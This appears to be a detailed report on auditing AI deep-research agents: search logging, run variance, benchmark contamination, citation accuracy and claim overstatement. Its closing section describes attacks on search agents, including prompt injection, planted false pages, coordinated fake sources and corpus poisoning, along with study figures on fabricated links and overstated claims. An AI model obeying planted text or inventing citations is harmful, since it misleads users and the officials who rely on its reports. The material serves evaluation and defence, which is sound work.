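| Addresses | Full list on request | Returned with each search by default |
| Text of the pages found | No field described | Encrypted |
| Details of each citation | Address, title and position | Address, title and up to 150 characters of the page |

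With OpenAI's tool, a developer can learn that the model opened a page on the tax authority's website but not what the page said at the time. Downloading the page later isn't a reliable way to find out, because the page may have changed. The tool also limits how much text from the results reaches the model, and the developer can't tell which parts it left out.

The address list is also hard to interpret, because OpenAI describes it both as every address the search retrieved and as every address the model consulted. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that the model read every page listed. Reasoning models, however, return a separate entry for each page they open.

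The 150 characters that Anthropic quotes from a source are enough to include a savings limit but may leave out an exception two sentences later. To continue a conversation, the developer has to send the encrypted text of the search results back unchanged, and Anthropic's servers decrypt it for Claude. The developer can therefore have Claude read the same results again but can't read the encrypted text themselves.

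The encryption also makes it harder to diagnose mistakes when Claude writes code to filter its results. The developer can see that a search returned page 340 and what the code passed on, but not the paragraphs the code discarded. The setting that omits the unfiltered results also omits the queries that produced them. It doesn't reduce the number of tokens Claude uses, so an organisation that needs an audit trail has little reason to turn it on.

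Logging code can also miss failed searches. Anthropic's API returns a search error inside a response with a success status code, while a search that finds nothing returns an empty list. If the log doesn't keep the error, an auditor may conclude that no relevant pages existed when the search had failed.

### Running the search and keeping the pages

A developer who uses a hosted tool can download the page at every listed address as soon as the run ends. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a test of search agents, similarly saves the pages that agents cite before checking the agents' answers, because details such as prices change. A few sites blocked the automatic downloads, so people opened those pages by hand. Even an immediate download may differ from what the model read, since the provider may have used an older stored copy.

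Developers can save exactly what the model received if their own harness sends the queries, downloads the pages and passes the text to the model. They still can't see how the search company ranks its results, and some publishers may block their downloads.

Sharing the saved pages can be difficult because other people wrote them. *FVA-RAG* (2025) describes tests that used only saved search excerpts, with live search turned off. To avoid redistributing other people's text, the researchers published only the size and SHA-256 hash of each file. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and changing one character produces a different code. Anyone with a copy of the file can use the hash to check that it is the same one, but the file can't be recreated from the hash. The benefits office could give an outside auditor the hashes every month and show the pages only when someone disputes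 an answer.

*LongSearchEval* (2026) distinguishes three ways to repeat an evaluation. Recalculating a score from saved judgements uses the same data each time. Rescoring the saved runs with a judge model may give a different result if the provider has changed the model. Revisiting the live pages produces new evidence, because pages change, disappear or start to block visitors.

### Why runs differ

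Two runs of the same question can differ because the pages changed, the search engine ranked them differently, or the model made different choices.

*DR Tulu* (2025), a paper about an open deep-research model, compared Google's top ten results for 100 queries, each searched twice. When the two searches were almost simultaneous, the lists shared 7.67 results on average, with 5.64 in the same position. When the searches were a week apart, the lists shared 6.01 results, with 2.93 in the same position. Pages rarely change within moments, so most of the difference between the near-simultaneous searches must come from the search service. *Using the Web as an Implicit Training Set* (2019) attributes such differences to search companies keeping several copies of their index and updating them at different times.

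The differences can grow over time. *On YouTube Search API Use in Research* (2025) repeated the same searches for three months. By the end, only about 46% of the videos in each set of results were also in the first set. The later results also included older videos that the first search had missed, so deleted videos don't explain the change.

Model output varies from run to run even without the web. In the largest study of this variation, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 trajectories from coding agents working on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, each of which asks for a fix to a reported problem in real software. They ran every task ten times with each combination of three models, two harnesses and two temperature settings.

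The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. Setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the variation. Runs usually diverged within the first 1% of their text. In one case, two runs of the same model began with the same 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". They looked in different places after that, and only the second fixed the problem.

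An average score can hide how unreliable an agent is on individual tasks. If an agent succeeds in c of m runs, the chance that k runs picked from them at random all succeed is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If the benefits service answers a question correctly in eight of ten runs, three claimants who ask it have only a 47% chance of all getting the right answer. One coding agent solved 34.4% of tasks per run on average but only 15.5% in all of five runs.

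The coding agents didn't search the web, so these percentages don't apply directly to deep research, but the advice about small gains probably does. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine full runs of each agent, and a 1-point improvement about 36. If a builder changes a prompt and the score on a single run rises by two points, that is weak evidence that the change helped.

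### How much deep-research reports vary

Pykälä and Kaski gave Google's agent the same open-ended question about cybersecurity ten times, all in a short period in April 2026. The median report had about 5,300 words and cited 79 different addresses. They compared each pair of reports by dividing the number of items in both by the number in either:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The median was 0.12 for names, such as those of organisations, hacking groups and products, and just over 0.01 for cited addresses. At these medians, two reports of typical size, each with 162 names and 79 sources, would share about 35 names and only one or two sources.

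Well-known names, such as those of countries and hacking groups, recurred most often, while those of security products and techniques rarely did. New names kept appearing at about the same rate up to the tenth report, so even ten runs were far from covering everything the agent might mention.

The study covered only one question and one system. It counted two web addresses as different even if they led to the same document, and it couldn't separate changes in the search results from changes in the writing. But *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) also describes markedly different reports from the same prompt with the deep-research tools of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI.

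In *Evaluating Stochasticity in Deep Research Agents*, Zhai, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2026) ran an agent ten times on each of 20 questions. They kept the search as steady as they could by using a search service designed to return the same results for the same query and by finishing all the runs within 50 hours. They set the temperature to 0 except in one part of the agent at a time: writing queries, summarising results or reasoning about them.

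Randomness in the earliest steps caused the most disagreement between runs. When one part of the agent used a temperature of 0.5 at the first step, two runs gave different answers 51% of the time on average, compared with 32% at the third step. An early difference affects more of the run because it changes what the agent searches for next and more steps follow.

For lists of citations or findings (single factual claims), the researchers' measure of the difference between two runs works out as

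d = 1 − |A ∩ B| / √(|A| · |B|)

The score is 0 if the lists are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. In a second test, with a more capable model and harder questions, the average was 0.62 for citations and 0.83 for findings. Google's agent's typical figures convert to about 0.98 for citations and 0.79 for names. The content of the reports varied by a similar amount in both cases, but the sources varied much more on the live web. Unstable search results may be one reason, although Google's agent also had a broader question and cited many more pages.

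To reduce the variation, Zhai and colleagues also made the agent write its summaries and reasoning in a fixed format. At the early steps, they had it propose several sets of queries and send only the queries that appeared in every set. The average difference across answers, findings and citations fell from 0.69 to 0.47. They call this a 22% reduction, but it is a drop of 0.22, or about a third. Accuracy rose from 24% to 36%, though 20 questions are too few to rely on that gain.

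With a full record, an auditor can test the causes separately:

| Repeat this step | If the outcome differs |
|---|---|
| Download the saved addresses again | The pages changed, or the site now treats visitors differently |
| Send the saved queries again | The search engine's index or ranking changed |
| Give the model the saved text from one step again | The model, or the way the provider runs it, varied |

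The third test requires the same model to be available. OpenAI says it will shut down o4-mini on 23 October 2026. After that, auditors can still read the record of a run that used the model through OpenAI, but they can't repeat the run there.

### Frozen copies of the web

Freezing the pages and the index removes the first two causes. BrowseComp-Plus does this with a collection built around its own questions. *AgentWebBench* (2026) uses a more general copy of the web, ClueWeb22-B, which has about 200 million pages collected in 2022, including 87 million in English.

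The copy omits everything published since 2022, including any change to a savings limit. Its creators also favoured important pages and filtered out spam, so a good score on the copy doesn't show that an agent can deal with the unreliable pages it would find on the live web.

A frozen copy also limits which questions researchers can ask. For its deep-research test, *AgentWebBench* took questions from an earlier benchmark and kept only the 331 whose supporting documents were in the collection. This is fair to the agents, but it removes cases where the right response is to report that the evidence is missing.

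An organisation can compare models and prompts on a frozen copy, where the search engine can't cause differences in scores, and then save complete records of live runs to find problems that the copy leaves out. Cache-only search can't replace the frozen copy because the customer can't fix the cache's date.

### Finding leaked answers in the record

Many benchmark questions are on the web with their answers, so an agent that searches the web during a test may find the answers there. Researchers call this search-time contamination. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked for it on six sets of medical questions. They mainly used Tongyi Deep Research, an open system whose queries, pages and reasoning they could record in full.

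They distinguished three levels of contamination and detected each from a different part of the record:

| Level | What the agent found | How the researchers detected it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark metadata | A search result that pointed to the benchmark or an exam site | They matched addresses against patterns, such as dataset-hosting sites and benchmark names |
| Question context | A page with the question's wording but no answer | They divided the longest stretch of text shared with the question by the question's length |
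| Explicit answer | A page with both the question and its answer | A judge model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, read the page text |

The researchers compared the judge with human readers on two of the sets. On one, it found 83.3% of the leaked answers and raised no false alarms. On the other, where people checked only the cases it had flagged, 94.85% of the flags were correct. The last two methods need the text of the pages, which neither hosted search tool returns in readable form. A developer using either tool would have to download the pages again, and they may have changed since the run.

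On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent found an explicit answer for about a quarter of the questions. The agent's current answer was right 19% of the time at the turn when the explicit answer appeared, and 79% of the time at the next turn. Counting turns without an answer as wrong exaggerates this jump somewhat, but doesn't explain all of it. Finding the benchmark's name or the question's wording didn't reliably help.

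Wang and colleagues say that contamination can inflate scores by up to 4%. The figure is based on an agent's answers to 149 questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of very hard questions. It appears to be the gap between the agent's score on all 149 (24.8%) and its score on the 77 with no sign of contamination (20.8%). This comparison assumes that both groups are equally difficult. The agent found an explicit answer to only three of the 149 questions. Excluding those three questions, its score would be about 23.3%, a drop of 1.5 points.

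The same comparison does not work on MedMCQA, where the agent scored higher on questions with no sign of contamination (90.2%) than on the whole set (87.3%). Harder questions probably lead to longer searches, which are more likely to turn up a benchmark page. Removing only the questions with explicit answers lowers the score to about 85%. The effect on the total score is therefore a few points, even though the agent had access to the answer in a quarter of the cases.

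Commercial systems provided less information. For Gemini Deep Research, the researchers had only the final answers, summaries and URLs visited, so they compared the text of those pages with the questions and checked the matches by hand. For 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set based on the US medical licensing exam, the agent had visited a page containing both the question and its answer. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so the score would not have raised suspicion.

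Restricting the sources doesn't always prevent contamination. Valyu Deep Research, which appears to search curated sources such as PubMed, had no leaks on the same 100 questions. But on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles, its leakage rate was 78%.

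## Checking the sources and citations of a finished answer

A saved run lets an auditor see what the model read, but most people who receive a report have only its text and links. They need to find out whether each cited page exists, whether it supports the sentence, whether it is a source worth trusting, and whether the report left out something important. Suppose a deep-research system that can search both the benefits office's pages and the open web writes this report:

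| | Sentence | Citation | What a reviewer finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | This report explains who can get the winter supplement. | None | No claim to check |
| 2 | The savings limit is £10,000. | Page 212 | Supports it |
| 3 | The same limit applies to couples. | Page 212; a charity's page | Page 212 supports it; the charity's page doesn't mention couples |
| 4 | Money in current accounts counts as savings. | Page 214 | Supports it |
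| 5 | The value of a home doesn't count. | None | Needs a citation |
| 6 | The limit last changed in 2019. | A news article | The link leads to an error page |
| 7 | About 40,000 people receive the supplement. | A forum post | Gives the figure, but no source for it |
| 8 | Most refusals concern savings. | None | Needs a citation |
| 9 | Claimants can appeal within one month. | Page 88; a tribunal's website | Both support it |
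| 10 | Nobody with more than £10,000 can get it. | Page 212 | Supports it, but page 340 exempts recent inheritances |

The charity's page exists but doesn't support the sentence that cites it. The forum post supports its sentence, but the office shouldn't rely on it. Page 212 exists, supports sentence 10 and comes from an official source, but sentence 10 would still mislead a claimant who has just inherited money.

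### Precision and recall

Citation precision is the share of citations that support their sentence. The report has nine citations, and all but the charity's page and the news article do so:

precision = 7/9 = 78%

Citation recall is the share of claims that have a supporting citation, among those that need one. Sentences 2 to 10 need one, and sentences 5, 6 and 8 lack it:

recall = 6/9 = 67%

If the system deleted the two bad citations, precision would rise to 100% and recall would stay at 67%, so an auditor needs both numbers. Sentences 7 and 10 count as successes under both measures, so neither measure detects the forum post or the missing exemption.

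Studies also differ in what they count as support. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for deep-research reports, instructs its automatic checker to record "partial" when a source covers only part of a claim. The checker may combine several sources, and it must not treat a failed download as a contradiction. A study that allows only yes or no has to count each of these cases as supported or unsupported, so its percentages may not be comparable with those from *CompareDR*.

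### Eight answer engines in March 2025

One early audit came from the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar (2025), in *Tow Center's Latest Report on AI Search Engines*, announced it on 5 March 2025, and CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* gives the details. (CJR is the *Columbia Journalism Review*.)

The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers and picked an excerpt from each article. They used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original among its first three results. For each excerpt, they asked eight tools for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, which made 1,600 queries.

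Overall, the tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles, but expressed doubt in only 15 responses and never declined to answer. Grok 3 linked to an error page in response to 154 of 200 prompts, and often gave a made-up URL even when it named the right article.

The test used an unusual task, finding the source of a quotation, and the researchers ran each query only once. Its results are also of little use for judging today's products, because their makers have replaced most of the models tested. Einarsson and colleagues regard miscited references as a diminishing problem. Later audits support this view for links, but much less for the content of the linked pages.

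### Links that don't open

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked the web addresses that ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, all from 2025 or earlier, cited when answering 100 research questions. The researchers counted an address as invented if it didn't open and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy.

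Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the cited addresses didn't open, and 3% to 13% were invented by this definition. Google's deep-research agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, cited 113 addresses per question. At its rates, a typical report would contain about 21 dead links, 15 of them invented. OpenAI's agent cited 41 addresses per question. About 10% of them didn't open, but most of those pages had once existed.

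Rao and colleagues say their figures for invented links are lower bounds. But the figures could also be too high, because the archive doesn't hold every page and a real page missing from it would count as invented.

Software can remove most dead links from an answer. The researchers gave three models a small link checker to use while writing answers to 435 questions. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1 and to below 1% for the other two, although the researchers also classed 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final links as probably invented. The checker could not classify 10% to 20% of links, mostly because of paywalls, blocked visits and slow sites. The researchers opened 600 of these links in a real browser, and 89% led to pages that were live or blocked only to software. The checker doesn't read the page, so a model can pass the check by replacing a dead link with a working one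 that doesn't support the claim either.

### Real pages that don't support the claim

In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of agents on biomedical research questions, almost every citation led to a real record. A judge model checked each record's title and abstract and classified 15.9% as not supporting the claim. Some of the full articles may support the claims, so the true share could be lower.

Citations are much more reliable when a model searches before writing. *MagTrace* (2026) had models report the magnetic properties of materials, with citations, and scored whether each cited paper existed, was eligible and supported the claim. The score was 0.425 for closed-book answers, 0.812 after one search and 0.867 for a full agent. Among citations that led to a real paper with a readable abstract, the abstract contradicted the claim 17% of the time for closed-book answers, 5% after one search and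 7% for the agent.

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) is one of the broadest comparisons of recent models. The researchers gave 14 models a search tool and 130 research questions. Software split each model's reports into sentences, matched the sentences with their citations and downloaded the cited pages. Judge models decided whether each page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. The table shows six of the 14 models.

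| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

GPT-5.4 had the best links of the six, but its citations were nearly the worst at supporting its claims. A reader who clicks a few links and sees the expected topic would probably trust the report too much.

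The matching rule makes the scores in the last column somewhat too low. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to every uncited sentence before it. In the benefits report, it might check sentence 5, about homes, against the news article cited in sentence 6. The judge also failed a sentence if the page lacked the fact or left the judge uncertain. The column therefore mixes wrong citations with missing ones, and 47.7% doesn't mean that the other half of GPT-5.4's statements were false.

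Onweller and colleagues also varied the maximum number of tool calls from 2 to 150. As the limit rose, the rate at which cited sources supported the report's claims fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. The average drop was 42 percentage points, which the paper reports as 42%. Most links still worked, and most sources were still on topic. The researchers attribute the drop to information overload. A longer search probably also produces a longer report with more detailed claims, which are harder to support. *MagTrace* found a small overall benefit from searching further, so the decline may depend on the task and the harness.

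### Missing citation or false claim

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured citation precision and recall on the same reports. Nvidia's open-source system AI-Q had 87.6% precision and 64.5% recall on 50 questions. Most of its citations were good, but more than a third of the claims that needed support had none.

Low recall can mean that a true sentence lacks a label or that the system made something up. To separate the two, Hirsch and colleagues traced bad sentences back through the system. AI-Q uses several agents: some search, some write notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. At each stage, a judge model looked for one of four errors:

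- The agent's input did not support the sentence.
- The input supported it, but only in notes that had no citation.
- The input had a citation, and the agent dropped it.
- The agent kept some of the necessary citations but not all.

About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports were unsupported claims, and the rest concerned citations. 85% of all the errors began with the orchestrator. Another system, MS-Agent, sometimes cited numbered internal notes that readers can't open. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, had a recall of only 7.1%, and 95% of its errors were unsupported claims. It often attached an invented statistic to a real source. A reviewer should therefore treat a missing citation in an MS-Agent report quite differently from one in a TrajectoryKit report.

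Telling AI-Q's orchestrator not to use uncited information raised recall to 69.6% and precision to 91.0%. The standard errors are two to four points, so part of that gain may be chance.

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) audited nine public search and deep-research products on 303 questions. For every statement, it recorded which sources were cited and which of the listed sources supported the statement. In the paper's worked example, four of seven citations are correct, so precision is 57%. The sources could have provided ten correct citations, so the report made 40% of the possible correct citations, a measure the paper calls citation thoroughness. This is stricter than recall, which requires only that each claim have enough support.

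In the deep-research modes, precision ranged from about 50% to 79%, with GPT-5 highest. However, Gemini's precision is 50.3% in the paper's table and 40.3% in its text. The table also lists 58.0% of Perplexity's citations as correct but 97.5% of its relevant statements as unsupported by any listed source, which is hard to reconcile.

### Which sites the answers cite

A citation can be accurate even if the source is poor, as with the forum post. Experts in the Icelandic study flagged at least one source in 35% of web answers.

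Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) compared the cited sites on a much larger scale in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*. In summer 2025 they collected 55,936 queries, mostly from trending topics in the United States and related questions, and ran them on six tools based on language models and on Google and Bing.

The language-model tools cited an average of 4.3 pages per response, compared with 10.3 on the first results page of the traditional search engines. Of all the domains, 37% appeared only in the language-model tools, 38% in both types, and about a quarter only in Google or Bing. Someone who switches from a search engine to an answer engine therefore sees a substantially different set of sites.

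Language-model tools tended to select pages with simpler text and more links to other sites. Copilot and Gemini cited much less popular sites on average than Google did, while the sites ChatGPT cited were about as popular as Google's. Grok cited no website in 82% of its responses and Gemini cited none in 38%, so readers of those responses had no sources to check.

Of 125,555 domains, including those from Google and Bing, 439 (0.35%) were malicious, meaning that at least two of 97 security companies had flagged them. The share ranged from 0.23% for Google and Perplexity to 0.42% for Bing, with the other language-model tools in between. Citing fewer pages didn't make the answer engines' selection safer, though the results don't show that answer engines are generally more dangerous.

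Security flags also don't show whether a page is true. To measure credibility, Zhang and colleagues used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which grades news outlets. The ratings cover only some of the cited sites, and about half had only a category, which the researchers replaced with an average score. The language-model tools had no general advantage on this scale, and Gemini scored lowest. Such ratings apply to whole sites, so they can't identify an unreliable page on a reliable site.

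According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), no current benchmark checks the claim, the citation, the passage and the reliability of the source together. A high citation score usually does not measure the quality of the sources.

### What the report left out

A report can cite sound sources accurately and omit the conditions that they attach to a conclusion. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, call this smoothing. Their method looks for evidence on both sides:

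1. A model extracts the report's main conclusions.
2. One agent searches all the cited documents for evidence that supports each conclusion, and another searches the same documents for evidence that limits or contradicts it.
3. A model groups the findings by topic so that evidence on the same point appears together.
4. A judge model scores the conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). A score of 3 or more means a material overstatement.

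In one example, a report concluded that one image-generation method looked more promising than another. A cited paper reported that people preferred the first method's images, but a table in the same paper showed that method scoring worse on an automatic test. An ordinary citation check would stop after finding the supporting passage.

| System | Conclusions with a material overstatement, across four question sets |
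|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25–27% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23–32% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45–54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46–60% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% |

Singha Roy and colleagues think failing to open sources contributes to smoothing, because Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited. But Luna was one of the two systems that overstated least, so failing to open sources can't explain the differences between systems.

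The method searches only the cited documents, so it would pass sentence 10 of the benefits report, which never cites page 340. *DeepTRACE* tests for omissions without relying on the sources, but only for debate questions. It classifies an answer as one-sided unless it includes arguments both for and against, so one sentence of counterargument is enough to pass. It found that 54.7% of GPT-5's deep-research answers and 94.8% of Copilot's were one-sided.

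A reviewer has to know the subject or run a separate search to find a missing fact. The office can search its own 500 pages for exemptions and find page 340. On the open web, the reviewer can never be sure the search has covered enough.

### What citations can't show

Even when every citation is accurate, a report may have been shaped by sources it doesn't cite. Suppose the forum post also claimed that inheritances always count as savings, so the model didn't look for an exemption. It then cited page 212 for sentence 10. A reviewer would open page 212, find the limit and approve the sentence, but would see no sign that the model had stopped searching because of the forum post.

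The chat products discussed earlier often made claims that matched pages they had retrieved but never cited. A model may also answer from memory and add a suitable citation afterwards. Conversely, a long source list can include pages that the text never uses. In *DeepTRACE*, YouChat's deep-research mode left 66.3% of its listed sources uncited.

Logs of the pages read can reveal some of this hidden material, and swapping documents can test whether it affected the answer. Zhang and colleagues compared only the citations that users see, so their comparison can't show which sites influenced the models.

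### Sixty citations by hand

The table below compares the work needed to fully check a 60-citation web report, a report of the same length drawn from the office's approved pages, and a typical short answer from those pages. The times are assumptions.

| Task | Web report, 60 citations | Approved pages, 60 citations | Approved pages, 2 citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the source and find the passage | 60 × 2 min = 120 min | 60 × 0.5 min = 30 min | 1 min |
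| Compare it with the sentence | 60 × 3 min = 180 min | 60 × 3 min = 180 min | 6 min |
| Judge the source | 40 sites × 4 min = 160 min | Already done | Already done |
| Look for omissions | 60 min | 30 min | 10 min |
| Total | 8 h 40 min | 4 h | 17 min |

An approved corpus roughly halves the work of checking a report of the same length. The reviewer still has to compare every sentence with its source, because a model can misread an approved page as easily as any other. The short answer saves almost four more hours, mainly because it has only two citations to check.

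Staff also have to approve the pages in advance. If they spend ten minutes on each of the 500 pages, approval takes about 83 hours, which the office recovers after 18 long reports. Each later change to a page adds more work.

The assumed times may be too low. In the study by Hirsch and colleagues, graduate students needed about ten minutes to check each sentence, though they had to compare it with everything the agent had received. At that rate, 60 sentences would take about ten hours.

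*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that systems should link every key claim to specific evidence and make checking easy. Showing the exact passage beside each sentence of a report would save much of the two minutes in the first row, although the reviewer would still need to read the surrounding text for exceptions.

### What automatic checkers save

A judge model can compare sentences with sources in minutes, but its verdicts are only moderately reliable. Hirsch and colleagues' judge assigned the same label as people to 76% of 50 sentences. Corrected for chance, that agreement (kappa) was 0.62, compared with 0.71 between two people working independently. In *DeepTRACE*, the correlation between the judge and people on 100 support decisions was 0.62.

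Partial support seems particularly difficult to judge. The survey *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) lists a test in which models classified claims as fully supported, partially supported or unsupported. They were right between 49.6% and 70.0% of the time, and giving them more information didn't always help.

Checkers can also reject genuine sources that they can't find. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) tested them on legal citations. When a real citation was missing from CourtListener, a database of American court records, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged it as invented 65.9% of the time. The rate was 25.0% for GPT-5 and 10.9% for a Claude Code agent running on Opus 4.8. The Claude agent often looked for the case elsewhere, but it then confirmed the case's content without verifying the citation number.

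In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026), six systems made 38 claims that a particular paper came close to answering a research question, and independent checks rejected 26 of them. When the systems checked their own claims, they rejected 21 of the 26 wrong ones and kept 9 of the 12 correct ones.

A checker with those rates would flag about 12 of the 15 bad citations in the 60-citation web report, and about 11 of the 45 good ones. The reviewer would open those 23 and skip the other 37, of which about 3 would be bad. This would save only about three of the 8 hours 40 minutes, because the reviewer would still have to judge the sources and look for omissions. The rates come from only 38 claims of a different kind, so the office should measure its own checker on citations that staff have already examined.

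Staff should also open some of the citations that the checker passes. If they check 20 of 60 citations at random and find no errors, that is fairly strong evidence that fewer than seven are bad, because a sample of that size would miss all seven only about 5% of the time. When a report is used to decide one person's benefit, even one bad citation may be too many, so someone has to check them all.

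## Guarding against planted pages and leaking queries

Suppose a company publishes a page claiming that people must apply for the winter supplement through its paid service. If the benefits office's system searches the open web, it may read the page and send claimants to the company. A citation check would not catch this, because the link works and the page supports the sentence that cites it.

Searching the web also sends information out. Every query goes to a search company, and every page request goes to a website. If the model has just read a claimant's file, part of the file may end up in its next query.

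A planted page can state something false, which the model repeats, or contain instructions for the model to follow. Researchers call the second attack prompt injection. It can work because the model receives the user's question, the office's instructions and the page's text in the same context, and may treat a sentence from the page as an instruction.

### An invented contest

In 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain tested how easily he could plant a false claim. He describes the test in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. On his personal website, which gets little traffic, he ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, based on a South Dakota contest he had made up, and put himself first. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking as fact. Germain also found companies influencing answers about health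 products and personal finance in similar ways.

Katie Notopoulos of *Business Insider* then published an article about a later contest, which she claimed to have won, but the assistant still named Germain as champion. Germain thinks this happened mainly because other pages now repeated his claim, including his own BBC article explaining that it was false.

Nobody else had written about the contest, so no page contradicted him. Pages with the official figure would contradict a false savings limit, but there might be no page to contradict a false claim about a small local grant.

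Google now counts attempts to manipulate its AI answers as spam. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) dates the change to 15 May and describes it as a clarification of existing rules. The policy helps only when Google detects the planted page, and it doesn't protect a system that uses another search engine.

### One bad page among real results

To measure this risk without misleading the public, researchers can insert false pages into search results that only their test agents see. *SAFESEARCH* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used 300 test cases, 60 for each of five risks: misinformation, bias, advertising, harmful output and prompt injection. Each case paired an innocent question with one unreliable, model-written page. The test harness added this page after the five real results of the agent's first search. Another model then judged whether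 the page had its intended effect on the agent's answer.

They tested 17 models in three set-ups. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025.

| Set-up | Cases in which the page succeeded |
|---|---|
| One search, using the user's exact question | 90.5% |
| Up to three searches, which the model may choose to run | 77.8% |
| Deep research, with up to three rounds of two queries | 57.4% |

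On the open web, letting the model direct the search was safer than using a fixed query. More searching accounts for much of the difference. When the researchers forced the agent in the second set-up to run three, six or nine searches, the bad page succeeded in 49.9%, 43.7% and 36.7% of cases, respectively. But the page appeared only in the first search, so later searches added only ordinary results. An attacker who also planted pages for likely follow-up queries would lose less influence as the agent searched more.

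Dong and colleagues kept only cases that had already misled a small model, Qwen3-8B, so the percentages also don't measure how often the live web misleads agents. Two of their other measurements better reflect ordinary conditions. About 4.3% of 8,933 highly ranked search results came from content farms (sites that mass-produce shallow articles) or similar sites. When they turned search on for 1,000 health questions, the agent's yes-or-no answer changed in 46 cases, often towards accepting a risky or unproven treatment.

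Stronger models resisted bad pages much better. The safest combination the researchers name, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the second set-up, failed in 4.6% of cases. GPT-5 in the same set-up never followed an injected instruction, though other kinds of bad page still affected its answers. Users would probably not notice the problem, since a judge model gave answers in that set-up an average helpfulness score of 92.2 out of 100 with the bad page and 91.4 without it.

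### Planted pages that agree with each other

An attacker can publish more than one page. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested this on 13 newer models in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*. They wrote 44 questions asking for a product or service in health, finance, law or consumer technology. Each model answered every question once with clean search results and six times with different kinds of planted material, for a total of 4,004 runs. An attack succeeded if the answer recommended the attacker's brand.

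| What the planted material did | Average success across 13 models |
|---|---|
| Gave the model instructions that human visitors couldn't see | 0.3% |
| Gave false evidence that human visitors couldn't see | 2.4% |
| Made the false claim only in the search excerpt | 1.2% |
| Imitated one official-looking source | 14.2% |
| Imitated three independent sources that agreed | 24.8% |
| Imitated an official source, a review citing it and a forum post citing both | 37.2% |

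The models almost never followed these hidden instructions, but apparent evidence misled them much more often. A builder who tests only for prompt injection would therefore miss most of the successful attacks.

The success rate on Gemini 3 Flash rose from 39% with one source to 55% with two apparently independent sources and 77% with three. Repeating the same source or moving the planted pages up or down the list had almost no effect. This fits Germain's explanation of why his rival failed.

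Across all attacks, the success rate ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. Claude's rate is based on 264 attacks, so its true rate could still be about 1%. The attacks used fixed texts, and an attacker who adapted a page to one model might succeed more often. On the other hand, Chen and colleagues assumed that the attacker had already got a page into the results, which is often the hard part.

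GPT-5.4-mini was nearly as resistant, at 0.8%, but it ran only 1.4 searches per question, and the researchers suspect that it relied on its training data. If so, it may also be slow to update its answers when facts really change, so the benefits office should consider this result alongside the model's swap rate. Claude more often identified the planted results as possibly coordinated and based its answer on the other results.

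A model that resists planted pages on one kind of question may not resist them on another. The researchers asked both models about add-ons for OpenClaw, a program that runs AI agents. With planted pages, GPT-5.4-mini recommended an invented add-on in all ten cases and supplied the command to install it. Claude refused in all ten, but with clean results it had also rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons in eight of ten. A public service that rejected this much would steer users away from real products.

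### Poisoning a closed corpus

A closed corpus is also vulnerable to planted text. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier study, *PoisonedRAG*, in which inserting a few passages into a search index was enough to produce a false answer chosen by the attacker.

Inserting planted pages is the hard part for the attacker. To change the office's 500 pages, an outsider would have to take over a staff account or deceive the person who approves edits. Staff can also compare the index with the approved list, find a page that doesn't belong and restore a dated backup. Dong and colleagues point out that developers can audit and repair a curated collection in advance, whereas an agent on the open web has to deal with a bad page during the run.

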